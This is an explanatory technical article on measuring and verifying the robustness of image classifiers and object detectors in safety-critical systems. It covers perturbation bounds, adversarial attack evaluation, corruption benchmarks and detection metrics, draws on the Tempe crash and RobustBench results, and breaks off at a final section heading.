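# Testing, Verifying and Repairing the Robustness of Deep Learning Models in Safety-Critical Use

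## What robustness means, and what testing, verification and repair can show

A deep learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure sets by fitting them to example data. Its robustness is how far it stays correct when its input changes in ways that should not change the correct answer. For example, a slightly dimmed photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, and a robust model still labels it as one. Robustness matters most in safety-critical systems, where a failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Engineers examine it through testing (running the model on chosen inputs) and verification (proving mathematically that the model has some property). When a model fails, they may repair it by training it further or editing its weights directly.

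Programmers write the rules that conventional software follows, but a deep learning model gets its rules from data. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a review of 217 papers, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) point out that a specification must therefore cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. Nobody can read the weights of an image model and find the part that handles a particular condition, such as fog.

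Three kinds of model differ in what goes in and what comes out:

- An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list.
- An object detector takes an image and returns any number of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. It can miss an object, report one that is not there, misplace a box or attach the wrong label.
- A language-processing model takes text and returns either a label, such as "urgent" for a patient's message, or more text, for which there may be many acceptable answers.

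### A documented perception failure

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to a reconstruction by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It first labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four and a half seconds, it alternated several times between "vehicle" and "other" (an unknown object), then switched to "bicycle", to "other" and back to "bicycle".

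The label changes also made the software worse at predicting where the woman would go. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to steer around her. The system had reported no sensor fault during the trip.

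The perception failure was one of several failures that contributed to the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system while distracted by a phone. The design also suppressed braking for one second after the software recognised an emergency.

### The parts of a robustness claim

A robustness claim can be checked only if it specifies the model, the inputs it covers, the perturbation set (all the changed versions of each input that the claim covers) and the rule for what counts as a correct output. "The model is robust" is too vague to check. A checkable claim states that for every input x it covers, and every x′ in the perturbation set of x, the model's output on x′ is correct.

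A robustness claim is about a particular model and a particular set of inputs. For example, it might say that classifier A labels one photograph of a stop sign "stop" as long as no brightness value in the photograph changes by more than 8 steps out of 255. If A is trained for another night, or an engineer compresses its weights to fit the chip in the car, the new weights make it a different model, and the evidence gathered on A does not carry over. If A stays the same but the claim is widened to all daylight photographs of stop signs, it covers pictures that nobody has taken yet, and a perfect result on the first photograph is a single observation in its favour.

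Changing the perturbation set from small brightness changes to rotations of up to ten degrees creates a different claim, which A may fail even though it passed the original. The correctness rule matters just as much. If A labels an altered image "give way", a strict rule counts that as an error. A looser rule might accept it, because the car slows down for either sign, and forbid only labels such as "speed limit 80". For a detector, the rule must also specify how closely a box has to fit and what confidence counts as a detection. For video, it may require the label to stay the same from one frame to the next, a requirement the Tempe software would have failed.

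### The maximum per-pixel change

Much robustness research uses a perturbation set that is easy to state exactly. A digital colour image stores three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference between any pair of corresponding numbers:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = max over i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

An L-infinity bound of ε allows every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. Researchers usually rescale pixel values from the 0-to-255 range to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 steps becomes 8/255, or about 0.031.

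Suppose a pixel on the red face of the sign has the values (200, 30, 45). Changing it to (208, 22, 45) gives differences of 8, 8 and 0. The largest is 8, so the change is within the bound, and every other pixel in the image may change by as much at the same time. Changing it to (200, 30, 54) is outside the bound because one value changes by 9, even though the other two stay the same. A black sticker on the sign is also outside the bound, and a small rotation generally is too, because pixels along the edge of the sign change from red to background. A result for 8/255 therefore does not cover stickers like this or, in general, small rotations.

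The set is also too large to test exhaustively. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. If each can take 17 values (the original, and up to 8 steps either way), there are 17 to the power 3,072 permitted images, a number with about 3,780 digits.

The size of the bound varies with the data. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods using bounds of 0.15 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.031 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 0.007 for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). Read as per-pixel limits, these are about 38 steps, 8 steps and less than 2 steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Two models in such a study can therefore both be called "robust" even though one was tested against changes about 20 times as large. The bound also has a ceiling, because at 0.5 every image can be changed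 into the same uniform grey. The perturbation sets of a stop sign photograph and a speed limit photograph then both contain that grey image, and no classifier can label it correctly for both.

### Worst case, average case and natural variation

Worst-case robustness requires the model to be correct on every member of the perturbation set. Average-case robustness is the probability that the model is correct on a perturbation drawn at random from a distribution, which has to be specified. The two measures can differ widely. For example, suppose a test uses 1,000 altered versions of each of 100 sign photographs. The model misclassifies exactly one version of 40 of the photographs and classifies every version of the other 60 correctly. It is then right on 99.96% of the 100,000 versions, but robust in the worst-case sense on only 60 of the 100 photographs.

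Published definitions do not always make clear whether robustness refers to the average case or the worst case. You et al. define it as the model's expected correctness on x + Δ, where the size of Δ is at most ε, but the formula does not specify whether Δ is a random change or the most damaging one. Their experiments used adversarial attacks, which search for damaging changes, so the results are evidence about the worst case. An average-case claim is reasonable for random sensor noise, but it gives little assurance when somebody may be choosing the input to cause an error.

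Natural-variation robustness concerns changes that arise in ordinary use, such as fog, glare, a dirty lens or, for text, a misspelling. These conditions define the perturbation set, which has no simple bound on pixel values. Fog can change almost every pixel by far more than 8 steps and still leave the sign easy for a driver to read. An engineer can ask for either the average result over a realistic mix of fog conditions or the worst result up to a stated density.

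A current investigation by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), concerns variation of this kind. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. The regulator is concerned that the system fails to detect, or to warn drivers about, conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants that degrade its cameras. In further crashes found during the review, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation was still open in July 2026, so these are concerns, not final findings. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare,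 each reported separately, with the visibility range or fog density where severity varies. Such answers would show which conditions a claim covers.

High accuracy on ordinary test data does not show that a model is robust. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on data that the developers held back from training, usually collected in the same way as the training data. It covers only one member of each perturbation set, the unaltered image. After one of the repairs that You and colleagues studied, a digit classifier correctly classified 98.05% of its test images, yet attacks within the 0.15 bound succeeded on 82.33% of the test set. Test accuracy can also hide failures under natural variation. If 2% of the test photographs show fog, a model that fails on all of them can still score 98%.

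### The test oracle problem

All of these measures assume that somebody knows the right answer. For an original photograph a person has usually supplied it. For an altered or newly generated image nobody has, and the difficulty of deciding whether the model's output on such a test is right is the test oracle problem. (The oracle is whatever makes that decision.)

The simplest oracle gives the changed input the same label as the original. This is safe for a change of 8 steps on a clear photograph, but not for a change that can remove or alter the thing the label describes. If simulated fog completely hides a stop sign, the model cannot fairly be expected to answer "stop", and a tester who requires that answer will record a false failure. The oracle can also pass a wrong answer. A "6" rotated far enough reads as a "9", but a model that still answers "6" will pass the test.

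Rotating or shifting an image moves the objects in it, so the correct boxes for a detector must move too, and copying the original label is not enough. Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Human judges can settle many of these cases, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree about borderline images. Using a second model as the judge is cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes as the model being tested. Testers can also check a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs for two related inputs must relate, without knowing the correct output for either input.

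The Tempe crash shows how much test results depend on the choice of oracle. A person wheeling a bicycle could reasonably count as a pedestrian, and a tester might be tempted to accept "bicycle" as well. An oracle that checked only labels would then pass some readings taken while the software was predicting the wrong path.

### What a test, a proof and a repair can show

One failing test refutes a worst-case claim if the oracle is right. Passing tests are weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on how the tester picked them. If 3,000 perturbations drawn independently at random all pass, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate under that distribution is below about 0.1%. This is useful support for an average-case claim but very little support for a worst-case one. If the number of possible perturbations has 3,780 digits, a thousandth of them is still a number with 3,777 digits.

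A proof can cover the whole set at once. Formal methods, as Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, describe them, can give a mathematical proof that a system meets stated formal requirements. Zhang and Li also note why this is possible for a neural network at all: if training happens only during development, the weights are fixed afterwards and the network behaves deterministically, so an analyst can examine it before use. A network that goes on learning in operation needs checks while it runs. (Tambon and colleagues count testing as a non-formal kind of verification; people who build proof tools generally keep the word for proof.)

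A proof rules out failure only within the set of inputs the analyst specified. Proving that classifier A labels the stop-sign photograph correctly throughout the 8/255 bound shows that no image within that bound is an adversarial example, even one that attacks would miss. It does not show how the classifier behaves at 9/255, in fog, or on a photograph taken a metre to the left. If the attempt at a proof fails, the model may still be robust, because the method may have run out of time or been too imprecise.

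Unlike testing and verification, repair produces a new model, so an engineer has to repeat the tests and proofs done on the old weights. Repair can also introduce new errors. On CIFAR-10S, a variant of CIFAR-10 that mixes colour and non-colour images, You and colleagues found that a method called Editable Training cut the success rate of attacks by about 24% relative to the original model, but turned correct answers into wrong ones on 12.45% of all test images. None of the 16 methods they tested combined the best repair performance with better accuracy and no loss of robustness, fairness or previously correct answers.

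### Training, validation, repair and test data

How well an engineer can judge a repair also depends on the data used to evaluate it. A sound experiment uses four separate datasets. The training set determines the model's original weights, and the repair set supplies the failures that the repair method works on. The engineer uses the validation set to make choices during the repair, such as which of several repaired versions to keep, and leaves the test set untouched until those choices are made.

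For CIFAR-10, You and colleagues used 45,000 images for training and 5,000 each for validation, repair and the final test. They took the validation images from the usual training set and the repair and final test images from the usual test set. They chose this split because some earlier studies had used part of the test data for the repair itself, or had used the test set where they should have used a validation set.

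The original CIFAR-10 model classified 86.22% of 5,000 test images correctly and got 689 wrong. Suppose a repair method memorises the correct labels for those 689 images and changes nothing else. The repaired model would score 100% on the same 5,000 images but classify any new photograph exactly as before. Choosing the best of many repaired versions by their test scores also inflates the measured accuracy, though to a lesser degree, because the best version's lead will be partly due to luck.

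Robustness work makes it easier to contaminate the final test, because one photograph can have hundreds of altered versions. If a foggy copy of a test photograph ends up in the repair set, the final test is no longer independent, even though no two files are identical. Researchers therefore have to split the photographs into sets before altering them, and keep every version in the same set as its original. They should split video by whole recording, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

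## Measuring the robustness of an image classifier

After setting the test images apart, an engineer has to choose what to measure on them. Researchers use five main measures for image classifiers, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | Share of test images the model classifies correctly even under the strongest perturbation found | How often is the model right when somebody searches for a harmful change? |
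| Attack success rate | Share of images on which an attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one | How often does this attack work? |
| Smallest successful perturbation | Size of the smallest change to an image that makes the model err | How close is this image to an error? |
| Mean corruption error | Error on a fixed list of corruptions, such as blur and fog, relative to a reference model | How well does the model cope with degraded images, compared with other models? |
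| Probabilistic robustness | Chance that a perturbation drawn at random from a stated distribution leaves the answer correct | How often will random changes of this kind cause an error? |

### The denominator problem

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 760 of those stay correct under attack. Its robust accuracy is 760 out of 1,000, or 76%. The attack turned 190 correct answers into wrong ones, which is 20% of the 950 images the classifier originally labeled correctly and 19% of all 1,000. Papers use both figures as the attack success rate. Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% gives 24%, which also counts the 50 images the classifier got wrong before the attack.

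The gap between the attack success rate on correctly classified images and the rate on all images is wider for less accurate models. If a classifier gets only 500 of the 1,000 images right and the attack makes it misclassify 100 of those, the success rate is 20% of the correctly classified images but 10% of all images. Dividing by all images makes a poor classifier look hard to attack, because the classifier has fewer correct answers for the attack to change.

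The user guide of RobustBench, a public leaderboard and library of robust image classifiers, gives a small real example. A model classified 46 of 50 images correctly, and an attack succeeded on 19 of those 46. The attack's success rate is 41% of the correctly classified images, or 38% of all 50. The robust accuracy is 54%, because the model still classified 27 of the 50 images correctly under attack.

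Different measures in the same table can also have different denominators. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, divides by all test images for robust accuracy but only by the correctly classified ones for probabilistic robustness. It excludes misclassified images because keeping a wrong answer under perturbation is not a useful kind of robustness. The choice is reasonable, but the two percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

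### The smallest successful perturbation

Robust accuracy depends on a bound chosen in advance. A tester can instead look for the smallest change that causes an error on each image. The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, does this by minimising a sum of two terms, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives as:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(Z(x′)y − max over i ≠ y of Z(x′)ᵢ, 0)

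The first term is the squared size of the change, measured by straight-line (L2) distance. Z(x′)ᵢ is the score the classifier gives to label i, and y is the correct label. The second term is positive while the correct label has the highest score and falls to zero once a wrong label's score matches it. A search over the constant c balances the two terms.

These distances give the model's robust accuracy at any bound, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which the attack found no successful change within that bound. Plotting robust accuracy against the bound shows whether accuracy falls gradually or drops sharply just beyond the bound the developers chose.

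An attack may miss a smaller change that also fools the classifier, so the distance it finds is only an upper limit on the true minimum. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* that formal verification gives a guaranteed lower limit, though often a very conservative one.

### Projected gradient descent as a measuring procedure

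Since nobody can try every permitted image, testers estimate robust accuracy by searching for failures. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label, and the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase it. PGD works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random image within the bound.
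2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Bring any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and record a failure if the model gives a wrong label.

In symbols, with step size α and the projection written as Π:

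xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

*Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a framework for automated robustness testing, uses a bound of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and 100 iterations. A pixel value of 200 on the stop sign might rise to 202, 204, 206 and 208, then stay there unless the gradient changes direction.

PGD can show that an image fails but not that it is safe. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a weaker attack gives a higher number. On the 50 images in the RobustBench guide, one model scores 58% under a simple PGD attack and 54% under a version that adjusts its own step size.

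Testing with only 10 steps of PGD can make a classifier look fairly robust when a different attack would defeat it. Zhang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier whose training had focused on the most damaging of a set of random perturbations. Its robust accuracy was 41.79% under 10 steps of PGD, 33.45% under 20 steps and 0.0% under a C&W attack. For comparison, they tested a model that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. That model scored 50.86% under 10 steps of PGD, 49.46% under 20 steps and 49.18% under C&W.

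### Masked gradients

A model has masked gradients if adversarial examples exist but its gradients do not lead an attack to them. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But a change of 8 can push a pixel value over a rounding threshold and change the rounded value by 16, so the rounding stops PGD without removing the adversarial examples.

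Several results should make a tester suspicious:

- A black-box attack, which sees only the model's outputs, succeeds more often than a white-box attack, which also uses its weights and gradients. The white-box attack has more information and should do at least as well.
- Robust accuracy keeps falling as the tester adds steps, or drops sharply when the tester changes the loss.
- Random noise causes errors on images where PGD found none.
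- Robust accuracy stays high at very large bounds. At the 0.5 ceiling, no classifier can truly score above 10% on ten equally common classes.

*Auto-ART* runs some of these checks before the main evaluation. It compares white-box with black-box results, with a discrepancy threshold of 0.15, and tries small random noise. Passing these checks does not prove that the gradients are informative. RobustBench requires, among other conditions, that a model predict without randomness or an internal optimisation loop, since either can mislead gradient-based attacks.

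### AutoAttack and the RobustBench standings

Standard attack suites reduce the risk that a developer picks a weak attack or tunes it badly. The most widely used is AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes as an ensemble of four attacks that needs no parameter tuning. Two are variants of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, and a third searches for the smallest successful perturbation. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, so masked gradients do not stop it. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

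RobustBench ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, which is the AutoAttack result unless another attack has found more failures. These are some of the entries on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard on 2 April 2026, for an L-infinity bound of 8/255:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place: adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
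| The same model with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE defence | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The lower figures in the last column come from attacks outside the standard AutoAttack run. Some are adaptive attacks, which testers design to defeat a particular defence. MeanSparse, by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), adds an operation to a trained model that suppresses small variations of its internal features around their average. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise the first-placed model's robust accuracy by 1.57 percentage points. The adaptive attack used a smooth approximation of the operation when computing gradients, and robust accuracy fell to 0.61 points below that of the original model. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, MeanSparse again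 appeared to help (44.78% against 42.67%) until an adaptive attack reduced its robust accuracy to 42.25%. Bunzel, whose comparison uses only the AutoAttack figures, lists the MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

A standard suite is therefore a minimum. RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and invites adaptive evaluations so that developers do not just build defences that suit AutoAttack. For one older entry, a proof leaves little doubt about the true robust accuracy, which lies between the certified accuracy of 32.24% (the share of images proved safe over the whole bound) and the AutoAttack result of 32.64%.

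The highest known robust accuracy is now well above the 44.04% of an influential adversarially trained model published in 2018, but the leading model still fails on more than a quarter of the test images when changes are limited to 8 steps. Tests on larger photographs use a smaller bound. Bunzel reports a mean robust accuracy of 46.69% for 30 robust ImageNet models tested at 4/255.

Robust training also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared each robust model with a conventionally trained one of the same or a similar architecture and found mean losses of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. Robust accuracy reported without this comparison does not show this loss.

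### Corruption benchmarks

None of these figures measures how well a classifier performs in fog or with a badly focused lens. Researchers test this with corruption benchmarks, which apply fixed image-processing effects to ordinary test images. Most are modelled on ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the ImageNet validation images and described in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It has 15 types of corruption, covering noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity.

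Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare a model with AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. For each corruption, they add up the model's error rates over the five severities and divide by AlexNet's total. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 20, 25, 30, 40 and 55%, which add up to 170%, and AlexNet's add up to 340%. The model's corruption error for fog is then 50%, although its average error rate in fog is only 34%.

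AlexNet scores 100 by definition. In the original study, ResNet-50, a much more accurate network, scored 76.7, and the compact network SqueezeNet scored 104.4. Most of the improvement since AlexNet came from higher accuracy in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that many newer networks lost more accuracy under corruption than AlexNet did.

Training on the test corruptions was discouraged, but leaving out those exact effects does not ensure that the test corruptions are new to the model. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training data, and found that models generally do better on corruptions that look like the augmentations. For instance, overlaying shifted copies of an image looks like motion blur and improves results on it, even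 if the training data contain no blur as such.

To test whether robustness gains on ImageNet-C carry over to other corruptions, Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C̄ (C-bar). It has ten corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, with severities set to make the two benchmarks about equally hard for an ordinary model. Patch Gaussian, an augmentation that adds noise to square patches, cut the plain error rate from 58.1% to 49.3% on ImageNet-C, but only from 57.7% to 56.6% on ImageNet-C̄. Most of the improvement was specific to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruption types the way data is split, with some used for development and different ones for the final test.

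A training method can still clearly improve a model's results on ImageNet-C while helping little, or even hurting, on the newer ImageNet-C̄. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) proposes a method that strengthens the internal features least affected by corruption. It lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 on ImageNet-C̄. Adding it to a model trained with AugMix, an augmentation that mixes several altered copies of an image, lowered the error from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but raised it from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C̄.

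Models trained on images from the web are harder to test because they have probably already seen blur, noise and compression. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore created six deliberately artificial distortions in *LAION-C*, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, and found that the best models matched or beat the best human observers. They then fine-tuned one large model on images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, while its accuracy on undistorted images fell from 99.8% to 99.2%.

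Training on a known corruption can be appropriate when the robustness claim is about that corruption. If the claim is about fog, and the simulated fog resembles real fog, a model trained on fog may be exactly what the engineer needs. Its score is evidence of how it performs in that kind of fog, but little evidence of how it performs in glare. A score on images of stickers and mosaics is some evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar images, though a car may never encounter either.

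### Estimating a failure probability by sampling

A tester can measure probabilistic robustness without a search, by choosing a distribution of perturbations, sampling from it at random and counting the failures. A short calculation gives the bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate when 3,000 samples produce no failures.

Let p be the true failure probability. The chance that n independent samples all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

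(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in n = 3,000 samples, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.0998%. If the true probability were any higher, 3,000 samples without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. Showing a bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000 samples without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%.

Li, Sun and colleagues call a claim of this form PAC robustness, for "probably approximately correct". The claim specifies a permitted failure rate (here 0.1%) and a confidence (95%). They argue that counting passes and failures wastes information about how close each sample came to an error. Their tool, DeepPAC, also gives a probabilistic guarantee, but does so by fitting a linear function to the classifier's scores and checking that this function, with a margin for its own error, indicates no misclassification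 anywhere within the bound.

The bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. Zhang and colleagues gave an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier three kinds of random noise at the same nominal radius of 0.1. Its probabilistic robustness was 61.65% for uniform noise, 44.2% for Gaussian noise and 43.24% for Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values. The samples must also be independent. Ten foggy versions of each of 300 photographs make 3,000 images, but they are not 3,000 independent samples of driving in fog, because all ten versions of a difficult photograph may fail together.

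Even a perfect sampling experiment does not rule out a rare worst case. At a radius of 0.03, Zhang and colleagues measured a probabilistic robustness of 97.64% for that classifier, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.0%.

A simplified classifier shows how an image can pass every random test and still be vulnerable to an attacker. Suppose the classifier's safety margin is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, all with weights of the same size w, and each pixel may change by up to ε. An attacker can make every change lower the margin, reducing it by up to 3,072 × εw. Random changes mostly cancel out. If each is drawn independently and uniformly between −ε and ε, their weighted sum has a standard deviation of only 32 × εw. An image with a margin of 320 × εw is then ten standard deviations from failure, so random sampling will in practice never find an error, although an attacker can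 cause one by changing each pixel by just over a tenth of ε.

### Worst-case or probabilistic measures for safety decisions

Researchers disagree about which kind of measure should guide safety decisions. Zhang and colleagues favor probabilistic robustness, arguing that many applications need only keep the risk below an acceptable level and that removing every adversarial example is unrealistic. Engineers already treat other hazards this way, by estimating a residual risk and deciding whether to accept it. A worst-case test gives the same result for an image with one adversarial perturbation as for an image with billions, so it helps little in estimating how often sensor noise will cause errors.

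The argument depends on knowing how the perturbations arise. A one-in-a-billion failure probability does not protect against an attacker who can find the failure. Accidental perturbations follow a distribution, but the tester may assume the wrong one, as the three noise results suggest. A small failure probability can also be too high when the classifier processes many images. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about 108 misclassified frames. Whether these are harmless depends on whether they are scattered or consecutive.

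Worst-case measures also have a weakness as safety evidence, because the 8/255 bound is mathematically convenient but does not correspond to any particular road condition or camera fault. The worst case is still the right measure for deliberate attacks, provided the perturbation set covers what the attacker can do. For random sensor noise, the probability of an error is more informative if engineers have measured the noise in operation. Weather is an intermediate case, because nobody chooses it to cause an error but its distribution varies with place and season.

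Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training, which targets the worst case, usually improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, and they cautiously suggest that the special methods may have limited practical use. However, their measure counts only images that the model classified correctly before noise was added. At a radius of 0.03, a model trained with PGD kept 99.63% of its correct answers under uniform noise, against 97.64% for the ordinary model, but it classified only 83.83% of the unaltered images correctly, against 94.85%. Multiplying the figures gives roughly 84% of all images correct under noise for the adversarially trained model and 93% for the ordinary one. At a radius of 0.08, the adversarially trained model does better, with about 82% against 72%. An engineer choosing between the two models for random noise alone would need to know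 how strong the noise will be.

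## Measuring the robustness of an object detector

An image classifier gives one answer per image, which is right or wrong. An object detector can find three pedestrians, miss a fourth and draw a box around a shadow, all in the same image. A detector's score therefore has to combine how many objects it found, how many boxes it drew where there was no object, and how well the boxes fit.

### From boxes to a single score

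Scoring starts with the overlap between the detector's box A and the true box B, which a person has usually drawn. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the boxes share by the total area they cover:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 8 pixels too far to the right. The boxes overlap in 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the IoU is 0.67.

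The scoring program then matches predictions to objects, one class at a time. It takes the predicted boxes in order of confidence, highest first, and matches each to an unmatched true box of that class if their IoU reaches a threshold, such as 0.5. Matched predictions are true positives, and the rest are false positives, including any second box on an object that is already matched. A true box left unmatched is a miss. Precision is the share of predictions that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found.

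Both figures depend on how many low-confidence boxes the tester counts. Suppose the test images contain four pedestrians and the detector returns five pedestrian boxes:

| Confidence of box | Matches a pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.70 | No | 67% | 50% |
| 0.60 | Yes | 75% | 75% |
| 0.30 | No | 60% | 75% |

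Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each of the four pedestrians accounts for a quarter of the recall, and the one the detector never found contributes zero, so the AP here is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0), or about 0.69.

Mean average precision (mAP) is AP averaged over all classes. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic-light detectors, uses a common version that also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The box with an IoU of 0.67 is a true positive at the four lowest thresholds. At the other six, it is a false positive and the object counts as missed.

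Other studies use a single IoU threshold. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (Guo, Gao et al., 2026) requires an IoU above 0.5, while *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz et al., 2023) requires 0.7. A box with an IoU of 0.67 would count as a match only in the first study, so an mAP figure is hard to interpret without the matching rule.

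### Mean performance under corruption

To measure natural-variation robustness, testers apply the same kinds of corruption as for classifiers, such as noise, blur and fog, and compute the mAP for each type and severity. The mean performance under corruption is the average of these figures. With C types of corruption and S severities:

mPC = (1 / (C × S)) × sum of mAP over every type and severity

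Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is a detector's mean mAP on corrupted images divided by its mAP on clean images. A detector with a clean mAP of 40 and a corrupted mean of 24 has an rPC of 24/40, or 60%.

A tester needs both the ratio and the score on corrupted images, because the ratio measures how much of its performance a detector keeps, not how well it performs. A second detector that falls from 50 to 28 keeps only 56% of its score, but it is still the better detector on corrupted images.

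### Convolutional and transformer detectors

Several recent benchmarks use these measures to compare convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, with transformers, which process each patch of the image using information from the other patches. Either type of network can serve as a detector's backbone, the part that extracts features from the image.

The largest comparison is *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which covers 61 detectors, 25 corruptions and three attacks in 4,087 evaluations. It summarises each detector by its lowest mAP over all corruptions at a given severity. Detectors with transformer backbones did clearly better on this measure, although one convolutional backbone, ConvNeXt-B, came close. Under attack, transformer backbones were only marginally ahead of convolutional ones. Detectors with a higher clean mAP also tended to do better under corruption,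 but the benchmark showed no such link for attacks.

A drawback of the worst-case measure is that nearly every detector had a very low worst-case mAP, even if it did reasonably well on most corruptions, because it failed on a few, including fog and two kinds of motion blur. The attacks were general-purpose and used 20 steps, so attacks designed for detectors might find more failures.

Transformers are not more robust in all of the smaller studies. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) tested detectors that accept class names as text on three datasets, with 15 corruptions at five severities. The transformer-based Grounding DINO was more robust in complex scenes, but the convolutional YOLO-World did best in simple ones. In *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Wildfire Prediction Models* (2024), the transformer RT-DETR-l did much worse than the convolutional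 YOLOv8n at finding smoke in noisy images. At the noise level where they differed most, RT-DETR-l lost 86.5% of its mAP and YOLOv8n lost 50.8%.

Two benchmarks tested RT-DETR and three generations of YOLO on the same collection of everyday photographs. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found a similar steady decline in all four as corruption became more severe. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) presents its results as a check that the trend holds across architectures, not as a ranking. Real detectors also differ in size and training data, so network family is a weak basis for choosing one. An engineer would learn more by testing the candidates under the conditions that the robustness claim covers.

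### How mean average precision can hide a missed pedestrian

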